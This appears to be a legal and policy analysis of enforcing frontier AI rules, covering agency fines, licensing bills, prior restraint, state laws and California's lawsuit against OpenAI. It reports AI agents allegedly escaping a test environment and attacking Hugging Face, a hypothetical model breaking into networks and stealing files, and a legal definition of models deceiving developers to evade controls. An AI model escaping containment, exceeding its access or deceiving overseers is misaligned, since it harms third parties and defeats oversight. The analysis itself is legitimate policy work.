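The Office would have a strong case for fining Larkspur in-house only if the violation had no common-law counterpart. The answers in the last column below are estimates, since no court has ruled on an AI penalty of this kind.

| What Larkspur did | Closest common-law claim | Could the Office impose a binding fine itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Told customers that Heron had passed a test it failed | Fraud | Almost certainly not |
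| Protected Heron's files so carelessly that thieves copied the model and used it to harm others | Negligence | Probably not |
| Reported a serious incident ten days late | None | Possibly |
| Failed to keep its test logs | None | Possibly |
| Released a model without a licence | None | Possibly |

Each "possibly" depends entirely on the public rights exception. A fine for a late report punishes Larkspur just as a fine for fraud would, so under the reasoning in *Jarkesy* it also looks legal in nature. The Office would have to argue that the duty to report incidents, like the workplace safety duties in the 1977 case, was created by Congress and could not have been enforced at common law. That argument is respectable but may not last. The 2026 majority never discussed the exception, because it found that the FCC's orders were not binding. Thomas read the two decisions together as allowing agencies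 to collect penalties only after a trial in court, which would change every "possibly" to "no".

Real violations will also be hard to divide between the Office and a jury. Suppose Larkspur files its incident report ten days late and doesn't mention that Heron broke into a customer's network. The lateness is purely regulatory, while the omission looks like fraud if Larkspur meant to deceive. If the bill sends one charge to the Office and the other to a jury, Larkspur's lawyers can spend the first year arguing about where each charge belongs.

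### What a jury trial does to a fine

Collecting a fine can take many years when it requires a jury trial. The FCC accused AT&T in 2020 and ordered it to pay in 2024. If AT&T had refused, the government could have waited until 2029 to sue, and the court would then have tried the case afresh. Larkspur would probably have retired Heron long before then. Most of that delay comes from the agency and the deadline for suing, so a bill could shorten it by requiring the government to sue within, say, 90 days of the Office's order.

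Delay also reduces the fine's real cost. If no interest accrues and prices rise 3% a year, a $57 million fine paid five years late costs a company about $49 million in today's money. The company can also challenge the amount, which makes the agency's figure more like an opening offer in settlement talks. Thomas noted that a proper trial de novo would cover the size of the penalty, although some courts had only asked whether the FCC's figure was reasonable.

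The largest effect may be on deterrence. Heron earns $3 million a day, so a fine of $4 million a day should be enough to make Larkspur stop if it is sure it will have to pay. If Larkspur sees only an even chance that the government will sue and win, the expected cost falls to $2 million a day, and continuing is still profitable. The fine would then have to exceed $6 million a day to deter it.

### Agency fines or court fines

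The main arguments for agency fines are speed and expertise. An office that tests models every week can recognise a botched security test faster than a jury that has never seen one, and it can easily correct its own mistakes. The FCC, for example, reduced Verizon's proposed fine after reading the company's response. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Asking Supreme Court to Overturn Fifth Circuit's AT&T Fine Ruling* reports that the government also told the Supreme Court that the FCC would have no other way to seek monetary penalties without its usual procedure. Juries already decide patent and medical negligence cases with the help of expert witnesses, which weakens the argument from expertise.

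The argument against letting an agency impose fines is that it acts as both prosecutor and judge. The Office's leaders would approve the investigation, decide whether the Office had proved its case and set the fine, and a court would then defer to their view of the facts. The risk is greater in a field with few developers, because the officials may have negotiated with Larkspur for years and have strong opinions about it. Agency decisions can also depend on who holds office. The FCC's current chairman opposed the AT&T fine when he was an ordinary commissioner, though the agency still defends it.

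Congress could copy the FCC model and let the Office issue a non-binding order, with a jury trial if the company refuses to pay. At least eleven other federal statutes use a similar procedure, according to a brief that the Congressional Research Service cites. To be safe under *Jarkesy*, the bill would have to rule out interest, late fees and any use of the unpaid order against Larkspur elsewhere. This model works well when companies settle, but if Larkspur refuses, the Office's years of fact-finding carry no weight at trial.

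The law could also let the company choose between an in-house hearing and a federal court. Some members of Congress proposed this after *Jarkesy*, and the 2026 ruling arguably supports it, because a company that picks the agency voluntarily gives up its right to a jury. Larkspur might well prefer to describe its security flaws in a closed hearing rather than in open court.

Drafters can minimize constitutional risk by requiring a lawsuit for every fine, as state frontier AI laws do by relying on attorneys general to sue. But if the Department of Justice controls those lawsuits, it might decline a case because it lacks staff or has other priorities, and the Office would then have no way to punish even a clear violation. Congress can avoid this by giving the Office its own power to sue. That seems more useful than trying to preserve the Office's power to impose fines itself for late reports,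 since it would need trial lawyers anyway for anything resembling fraud or negligence.

*Jarkesy* concerned a money penalty, whereas an order to take Heron offline resembles the injunctions that courts of equity issued without juries. The Office could therefore probably suspend Heron for a week without a jury but need one to collect a fine for fraud, even if the fine were far smaller than the cost of the suspension. An agency that finds fines too slow may be tempted to use suspensions as punishment. A broader principle in Thomas's dissent, taken from Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate opinion in *Jarkesy*, would limit this by requiring the federal government to go through a court whenever it seeks to deprive a person of property. A licence is often property, so if a majority adopted that principle in full, it could threaten agency suspensions as well as agency fines.

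## Bills that would require a licence or government review before release

Refusing a developer a licence before it releases a model usually raises fewer due-process problems than suspending a licence it already holds, because a developer that has never held one has a weaker claim that the licence is its property.

Suppose Larkspur has finished a new model, Egret, and expects it to earn $3 million a day, as Heron does. Larkspur's required next steps would differ a good deal under a model bill from April 2024, a Senate bill from December 2024 and a House bill from November 2026. The two 2024 texts are no longer current, but they contain many of the design choices that drafters of a new bill would face.

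### The Center for AI Policy's model bill of 2024

*Model Legislation* (2024), from the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, offered congressional offices a complete draft of the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act to use in whole or in part. The act would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate.

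The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through the draft section by section. On his account, a developer's duties depended on how much concern its system raised:

- Low concern, which at first meant fewer than 10^24 training operations: no duties.
- Medium concern, from 10^24 operations: the developer registers its training plan in advance and tests the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any of several listed benchmarks, the developer has to stop training and report it.
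- High concern, meaning a system at or near the frontier or with a capability that could pose a major security risk: the developer needs permits.
- Extremely high concern: the agency would define this tier within 12 months and set its deployment rules within 30.

Egret would be a high-concern system, and Larkspur would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it) and deployment. Larkspur would have to apply again if the hardware, the model or its group of users changed substantially.

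Developers of specialised tools such as weather forecasting systems could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. When Neil Chilson criticised the draft in *Reason* magazine for regulating harmless systems, the Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) replied that the draft explicitly exempted them. If thezvi described the form correctly, developers would still have to file it to get the exemption.

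A panel of three officials, picked at random by the agency, would have 60 days to decide each application. The panel would score Larkspur's plans for monitoring Egret and shutting it down, the evidence that Egret reliably does what its developers intend, and the danger that it could copy itself or help someone build a biological weapon. It would also score the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation", so Larkspur could meet every technical requirement and still be refused a licence. thezvi supported most of the draft but thought officials could use this factor to exclude newcomers or an owner they disliked.

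After a refusal, Larkspur could appeal to a standing board, which could reconsider the case from scratch, and then to the courts. Training the model anyway was a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, as was lying in an application or knowingly breaking a permit's conditions. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit was only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year, so a developer that expected a refusal risked a lighter sentence by not applying.

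The draft's emergency powers went much further than an order against one model. The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights and halt all frontier AI work. thezvi defended the power, arguing that a president must be able to stop a truly dangerous project and that elections provide democratic control. But only a court could undo a mistaken order soon enough to help Larkspur, which would lose about $1.1 billion in sales from Heron over the year, so an election or a vote in Congress at the end of it would be little use to the company.

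### S. 5616: a ban after review

Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four other senators from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, S. 5616, on 19 December 2024. That Congress ended two weeks later, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, lists the bill as defunct.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. An Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would examine them, under a new Under Secretary with national security experience. Larkspur would have dealt with it in this order:

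1. Larkspur tests Egret with an evaluation that the Review Office has designed. The test compares what a person could do with Egret against a baseline, which is the same person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a frontier model.
2. Larkspur sends the Under Secretary written notice and the results.
3. The Under Secretary may open a review. She then has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it and five more to tell Larkspur the outcome.
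4. If she finds that Egret poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks of these kinds to national security, she may prohibit its deployment, and she has to explain why.
5. Larkspur can submit new material and ask for another review, or ask the Secretary of Commerce to change the decision. Each route takes up to 90 days.

If Larkspur tried both routes in turn and each took the full time, it would wait 185 days after the ban and lose $555 million in expected sales. The bill had no clause on court review, but Larkspur could still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. It could probably do so at once, because the Supreme Court held in *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993) that a person suing under that Act can skip an internal appeal unless a statute or rule requires it. The judge would apply the usual deferential standard and have no deadline to rule.

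Section 9 of S. 5616 would have punished anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model with up to ten years in prison. For every other breach, it said the Under Secretary "shall issue a fine" of up to $1 million a day, and it let the Attorney General ask a federal court to enforce the Act. The senators introduced the bill six months after *SEC v. Jarkesy*, in which the Supreme Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. Because the bill let the agency itself impose fines, a fined developer could have argued that it was also entitled to a jury.

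The prison term also had a gap, because it applied only to a model that the Under Secretary had already prohibited. If Larkspur released Egret without sending any notice, it would violate no prohibition and would owe at most a third of what Egret earns each day. An injunction would then be the only serious threat. The model bill had the same weakness, which any licensing law can avoid by punishing release without an application at least as severely as release after a refusal.

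### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. In his *Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), issued the day President Trump's voluntary review order appeared, Gottheimer had called the order a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth".

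MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, describes how the mandatory version would work. The Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). Before first releasing Egret, Larkspur would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* notes that it could extend the review only once, by another 30 days.

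Larkspur could generally release Egret only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. This requirement is a licence in the Administrative Procedure Act's broad sense, although "recommendation" suggests advice. Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 reports a penalty for releasing early or a special route of appeal.

Larkspur could probably challenge a recommendation in court. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) the Supreme Court allowed ranchers to challenge a wildlife agency's formally advisory opinion because it had direct legal consequences, as does an NSA recommendation that blocks a release. However, if the NSA thinks Egret can help someone make a nerve agent, its reasons are likely to be classified, and Larkspur's lawyers may have to argue against a report they cannot read.

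The bill went to two House committees and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in a friendlier Congress, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### When the government misses its deadline

The review deadline in the American AI Security Act protects developers because they may release a model if the NSA misses it. If Larkspur submits Egret on 1 March and the NSA extends the review, the 60 days end on 30 April. If the NSA hasn't finished by then, Larkspur may release the model.

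Under the model bill, by contrast, Larkspur needed a permit to deploy Egret, so a late decision by the panel had the same effect as a refusal. thezvi noticed that the bill's drafters openly allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to decide within 60 days. Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", but the court would normally order the agency to decide, not to grant the permit.

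S. 5616 is harder to interpret, because it required the Under Secretary to finish her review in 90 days but set no consequence for missing that deadline. Section 9 prohibited only the deployment of models she had already banned. Under that wording, Larkspur could have released Egret on day 91, or even on day 10 during the review, unless the Secretary of Commerce used his power to set timelines to impose a waiting period. A ban on day 100 would probably still have been valid, because the Supreme Court held in *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986) that an agency doesn't lose its power merely by missing a deadline for which Congress specified no consequence. The five-day limit for notifying Larkspur was stricter, because the bill made timely notice a condition of the power to ban.

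The 90 days in S. 5616 ran from the Under Secretary's "acceptance" of the notice, so a slow office could gain time by not accepting it. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used a similar delay with thalidomide. Under a 1938 law, a new drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, Kelsey distrusted the safety evidence and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the period each time. The drug was still unapproved when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval for sale and required the FDA to approve each drug.

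Kelsey was right, but an official with worse judgement could have used the same method to block a good drug. Congress also kept some automatic permission. A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its plan, unless the FDA objects. The different rule for trials makes sense because a trial exposes a limited number of people and the FDA can halt it.

AI bills could make a similar distinction. If the NSA finishes its review of Egret two weeks late, an emergency order can still take the model offline as long as Larkspur runs it on its own computers, but not once Larkspur has published the weights. Automatic release is therefore reasonable for a model that its developer can switch off, but a poor rule for one that anyone can download. S. 5616 treated both kinds of release as "deployment".

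A much stricter bill avoids deadlines by stopping work until the government is ready. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban AI that roughly matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has a process for reviewing models. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would then need authorisation to develop or distribute such models, and people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Delays in hiring the regulator's staff would lengthen the pause for every developer.

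### The free-speech objection

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's draft bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", thezvi reports. A prior restraint forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment, partly because the public never sees what the censor blocked and so cannot judge the decision. If a model's code or output is protected speech, a law that requires a developer to get permission before releasing the model looks like a prior restraint.

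The Supreme Court set out the conditions for a lawful one in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him for not asking. The Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may require people to submit films in advance only with these safeguards:

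- the censor has the burden of proving that the law doesn't protect the film;
- within a short period that the law specifies, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film;
- any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision;
- the court must decide promptly.

Maryland left it to the exhibitor to sue, and in the one reported case the first ruling took four months. Four years later, in a case about civil rights marchers in Birmingham, Alabama, the Court reaffirmed that a permit law for expression also needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards", so that officials cannot refuse permits to people they dislike.

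Later cases set specific time limits and narrowed the rule. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court read a customs law as giving the government 14 days to take seized pictures to court and the court 60 days to decide. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for adult businesses, the leading opinion still required a deadline and prompt court review. It no longer required the city to start the lawsuit or carry the burden of proof, because the city was not judging the content of particular films and a business that wants to open has a strong incentive to sue. *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004) clarified that such a licensing law must provide a prompt court decision, not just prompt access to court, but found that ordinary court procedures were usually quick enough. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require any of the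 *Freedman* procedures for park permits that had nothing to do with what the applicants wanted to say.

S. 5616 would probably fail if *Freedman* applied in full. The bill gives the Under Secretary 90 days before a judge must be involved, which is longer than the whole process in the customs case. After a ban, Larkspur would have to sue, prove its case under a deferential standard and wait for a court that has no deadline to rule. The model bill's limit is shorter, at 60 days, but its test includes an applicant's "reputation" and so is neither narrow nor objective. The American AI Security Act does better on time, because the restraint lifts automatically if the NSA misses its deadline. But if the NSA finishes on time and objects, Larkspur would again need a way to get a quick ruling.

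### Whether a model is speech or conduct

All of this assumes that releasing a model is speech. The best precedent for that view is a case about encryption. The government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that his code was expression, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. But the full court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. The comparison is also imperfect, because people can read and understand source code but not the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights.

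A developer can instead argue that the model's output is speech. Larkspur decides how Egret should answer and what it should refuse, much as an editor does, and its users have a right to receive information. Courts have not settled the question. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

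Defenders of licensing answer that the government can regulate what a model does as conduct, even if parts of it are expressive. The Second Circuit took this approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The program conveyed information to programmers, but it also made a computer perform a function, and the court allowed the government to restrict it for that reason. Such a restriction must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not burden much more speech than necessary. This test is far easier for the government to meet than the one for prior restraints.

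The argument that such laws regulate conduct rather than speech is strongest for hacking. Heron communicated nothing to anyone when it broke into a simulated water utility, and a law against releasing software that does this to real utilities would restrict speech about as little as a law against selling skeleton keys. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, where the danger may lie in a paragraph of accurate instructions. S. 5616 weakened the argument further by directing the Under Secretary to judge whether a model would produce "outputs" that pose certain risks. A judge could easily read that as the government deciding which information people may receive.

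Even then the government might win. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design, and the government dropped the case only after similar information appeared elsewhere. Duffield's "abjectly" is too strong for a narrow bill, though about right for some parts of the 2024 draft. A careful drafter would include the *Freedman* safeguards anyway. They put little burden on the government, since if the NSA has good evidence that Egret is dangerous, it can show that evidence to a judge.

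### The case for licensing and the case against

The strongest reason to require a licence before release is that refusing one would keep Larkspur from publishing Egret's weights, while punishing Larkspur afterwards would leave every copy in use.

According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer also said that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Testing whether Egret helps someone build a weapon may require classified facts about how such weapons work, which private auditors are unlikely to have. A mandatory wait also reduces the pressure to rush. If Larkspur alone spends 60 days on extra tests, it loses $180 million and perhaps its customers. It would fall much less far behind if its competitors had to wait too.

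The strongest objection is that officials have reason to refuse approval whenever they are unsure, and with frontier models they will often be unsure. An official who approves a model that later helps kill people will face hearings in Congress. If she delays a harmless model for six months, hardly anyone will notice, and the patients or small firms that would have gained from it will never know. The American AI Security Act also requires another review after any substantial modification. If Larkspur modified Egret substantially every two months, a new version would be under review for at least 180 days of the year. The old version could stay on sale, but even a change that made Egret safer might have to wait.

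Review before release can also miss dangers that arise earlier. New Jersey 101.5 mentions the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which came from a system that OpenAI itself was running. S. 5616 defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so it would not have covered a model that a developer uses only internally. The 2024 model bill would have covered that stage by requiring permits for training, but it would also have given the government far more control over ordinary research.

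The two sides disagree most about which mistake is worse. thezvi called the model bill's appeals process "backwards" because a developer could go to a panel, a board and then the courts, when the priority should be never to release a dangerous model in error. *Freedman* rests on the opposite assumption, that wrongly silencing someone is the worse error and the censor should have to prove its case. thezvi's priority seems right for a model that could help kill thousands of people. But very few new models will be that dangerous, and a law that treats them all as if they were will often be wrong at great expense.

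This favours a narrow review, like the NSA's, over permits for every stage of development. Congress could keep the 30-day limit and the single extension, but require the government to ask a judge for any further delay. The NSA would then have to show why it needs more time with Egret, and Larkspur could not release the model merely because the NSA's tests took a week too long.

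## Fines under the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws

Congress has not passed any of the licensing bills, and California, New York and Illinois, the three states that have regulated frontier developers, do not require licences. Larkspur can release Egret in these states at any time, as long as it publishes a safety policy, follows it and reports serious incidents. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation.

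### What each law punishes

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reserves its fines for a "large frontier developer". This is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Larkspur qualifies, because Heron alone brings in about $1.1 billion a year. The Attorney General can sue such a company if it:

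- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, such as its safety policy (the law's term is "frontier AI framework") or its report on a new model;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- breaks its own framework.

The fine depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million for each one.

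A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Few incidents count, because most of the definition requires a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. If Larkspur's model Heron escaped from a test and stole a customer's files without deceiving anyone at the company, Larkspur probably wouldn't have to report it.

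New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalty section, the New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026), lists almost the same four grounds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* also lists a charge of $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures. The state has opened its registration website, and large developers must register by the day the act takes effect.

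Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, with the same maximum fines of $1 million and then $3 million. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In December 2026, then, only California's duties are in force.

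### Larger fines, past and proposed

All of these maximums resulted from bargaining. California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 1047 would have capped fines at a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives as 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If Egret had taken $400 million of computing to train, Larkspur would have faced a fine of up to $40 million for a first violation and up to $120 million for a later one.

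That method has the advantage of automatically exposing bigger projects to bigger fines. But training costs are a poor guide to danger or profit. If Larkspur found a way to train Egret for a tenth of the price, its maximum fine would also fall by nine-tenths, although the model would be just as dangerous.

SB 53 originally set a maximum fine of $10 million, which legislators cut to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's 2026 amendment also cut its fines, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original New York version, preserved in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026), also provided for injunctions, but the current penalty section mentions only fines.

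Some New York lawmakers now back a bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, that would set fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, PYMNTS reports. It would also require annual outside audits and make a senior officer certify the company's filings. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) adds that the state would license the auditors and could limit the computing power that developers use.

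| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Maximum, first violation | Maximum, later violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million | $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in 2027 | $1 million | $3 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (New York) | Proposed | $1 million a day | $3 million a day |
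| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | 10% of training compute cost | 30% of training compute cost |

### When a fine deters

The standard way to judge a fine comes from the economist Gary Becker, who set it out in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of being caught × size of fine > gain from violating.

"Caught" here must include losing in court, because a company pays only its legal fees if the state discovers a violation but cannot prove it.

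A $1 million fine equals about 11 minutes of revenue for Anthropic, which said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $89,000 a minute. New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation equals about 34 minutes of revenue, and the $30 million fine in the original RAISE Act would have equaled less than six hours.

Revenue is only a rough guide, though, because the formula compares the expected fine with the extra money that the violation brings in, which for some violations is very little. Suppose Larkspur saves $50,000 in staff time by not writing an incident report, and has an even chance of being caught. The expected fine is up to $500,000, ten times what it saves, so the present law should be enough to deter it.

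However, the fines can be too small to deter a developer from skipping a safety test. If Larkspur releases Egret without the 60 days of outside testing it promised in its framework, it gains $180 million in sales. Suppose $60 million of this is profit after computing costs. If Larkspur has an even chance of being caught, its expected fine is at most $500,000, which leaves it more than $59 million better off. The fine would have to exceed $120 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable.

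A daily fine can reverse this result. Suppose RAISE Act 2.0 were law, a court treated the violation as continuing until Larkspur ran the tests, and the attorney general caught it after 200 days. The maximum fine would be $200 million. At even odds, the expected cost would be $100 million, well above the $60 million gain. But if the attorney general caught it after 40 days, the expected cost would be $20 million, and Larkspur would still have profited from skipping the tests. A daily fine is therefore largest for violations that stay hidden longest. This partly offsets the difficulty of detecting them, but it also gives a company that is already hiding a violation more reason to keep hiding it.

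A daily fine also gives a company a reason to end a violation. Under a flat fine, once Larkspur has paid $1 million for a missing document, it gains nothing by producing the document unless a court would treat further delay as a second violation.

Even a daily fine can be small for the largest developers. A fine of $1 million a day would be 0.8% of Anthropic's revenue at its May rate, however long the violation lasted. PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. Anthropic would take in that amount in about 17 hours at the same rate. The European Union avoids this problem by setting its maximum fines as a share of turnover.

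### What counts as one violation

The FCC's location-data fines depended heavily on how the agency counted violations, and neither SB 53 nor New York's penalty section specifies a counting method. Suppose Larkspur's framework contains 12 safety commitments and Larkspur ignores all of them when it releases Egret. A court could find one violation, because Larkspur failed to comply with one framework, or it could find 12. In California, the maximum fine would be $1 million for one violation and $12 million for 12.

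New York and Illinois allow larger fines for later violations. Suppose Larkspur breaks the New York law five times before the attorney general files her first case. If "subsequent" in that law means only later in time, the maximum is $1 million plus four times $3 million, or $13 million. If it means a violation committed after a court has found an earlier one, the maximum is $5 million. The second reading is better suited to punishing a company that ignores a warning, but under it the lower maximum would apply to every violation before the first judgment, however many there were.

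A small fine per violation can add up to a large penalty if a court counts many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court approved $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing and instructions for pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. For a daily fine, a legislature also has to say when a violation starts and ends. A false safety claim might count as a violation only on the day Larkspur publishes it, every day until Larkspur corrects it, or every day until the last customer who relied on it finds out it was false.

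### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, ten and a half months after SB 53 took effect. The suit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It says OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed safeguards that its public models have, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state says OpenAI had meanwhile assured the public that it tested its models under strict control. It also says OpenAI has admitted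 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

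The complaint's caption cites two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, roughly a continuing harm or danger to the community. SB 53 permits claims under these laws because its duties do not limit remedies under other laws. The state might even argue that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

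The older laws give the state two advantages. First, they don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. The Hugging Face attack killed no one, and OpenAI could argue that it happened during a test meant to draw out dangerous behaviour. Second, they let a judge order changes, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. The Associated Press adds that he wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

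The state is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the total would be $200,000, about what Heron earns in 96 minutes. If it instead counted each of a million users who had read a misleading promise about safety, the total could reach $2.5 billion. A judge would probably be reluctant to go that far, but lawyers on both sides will care how the court counts violations because the possible totals differ so much.

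The nuisance claim may be more expensive. California courts used the same body of law to order three paint companies to pay for dealing with lead paint in older homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But lead paint was in many homes, while the July attack hit one company. The state will have to show that OpenAI's testing endangers the public at large, which is mainly why the 80 other incidents matter.

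A judge will probably decide a penalty case without a jury. The Seventh Amendment, which stopped the SEC from fining George Jarkesy in-house, doesn't guarantee a jury in state civil cases. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that the state constitution doesn't require one when the government seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

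The case has barely begun. Bonta's newsletter of 22 November described the filing as that week's news, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Neither a ruling nor a formal answer from OpenAI had been reported by then.

### Are the fines too small?

The arithmetic supports the view that the fines are too small. A lawyer at Bond, Schoeneck & King called New York's fines "modest" and noted that the governor had pushed them down substantially.

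The usual reply is that a fine is only part of what a violation costs. A court judgment that Larkspur lied about Heron's safety would be public. Hospitals' and banks' contracts often require suppliers to obey the law, so the judgment could give them grounds to end those contracts. A company with Anthropic's revenue in May would lose $470 million if its sales fell 1% for a year, as much as 470 maximum fines in California. Lawsuits add to the cost. New York's act doesn't let private citizens sue for a violation, but an injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and cite the broken safety policy as evidence. Other states can also sue under their own consumer laws. Florida's case against OpenAI, filed in June 2026 over harms to ChatGPT users, seeks up to $10,000 per violation as well as damages and profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT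 public safety risks*.

Lost customers and private lawsuits can cost a developer more than the fine, but they are unreliable deterrents. Customers may not leave if every competitor has had similar trouble, which is close to what OpenAI now says about the industry. Most private lawsuits can't be brought until somebody has been hurt. Skipping a test causes no visible harm if the model is safe, so a developer could do it several times before anyone outside the company noticed. The fine has to be the main deterrent for that kind of violation, and $1 million is too small.

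### Do fines discourage honest reporting?

A company that reports an incident may be giving the state evidence against itself. Suppose Larkspur discovers a critical incident with Heron, and the report would probably reveal that Larkspur had skipped a promised test. If it reports, it faces a 60% chance of a $1 million fine for the skipped test, an expected cost of $600,000. If it doesn't report, it faces a 20% chance of being found out and fined $1 million each for the skipped test and the missing report, an expected cost of $400,000. Larkspur would therefore expect to pay $200,000 less in fines by not reporting.

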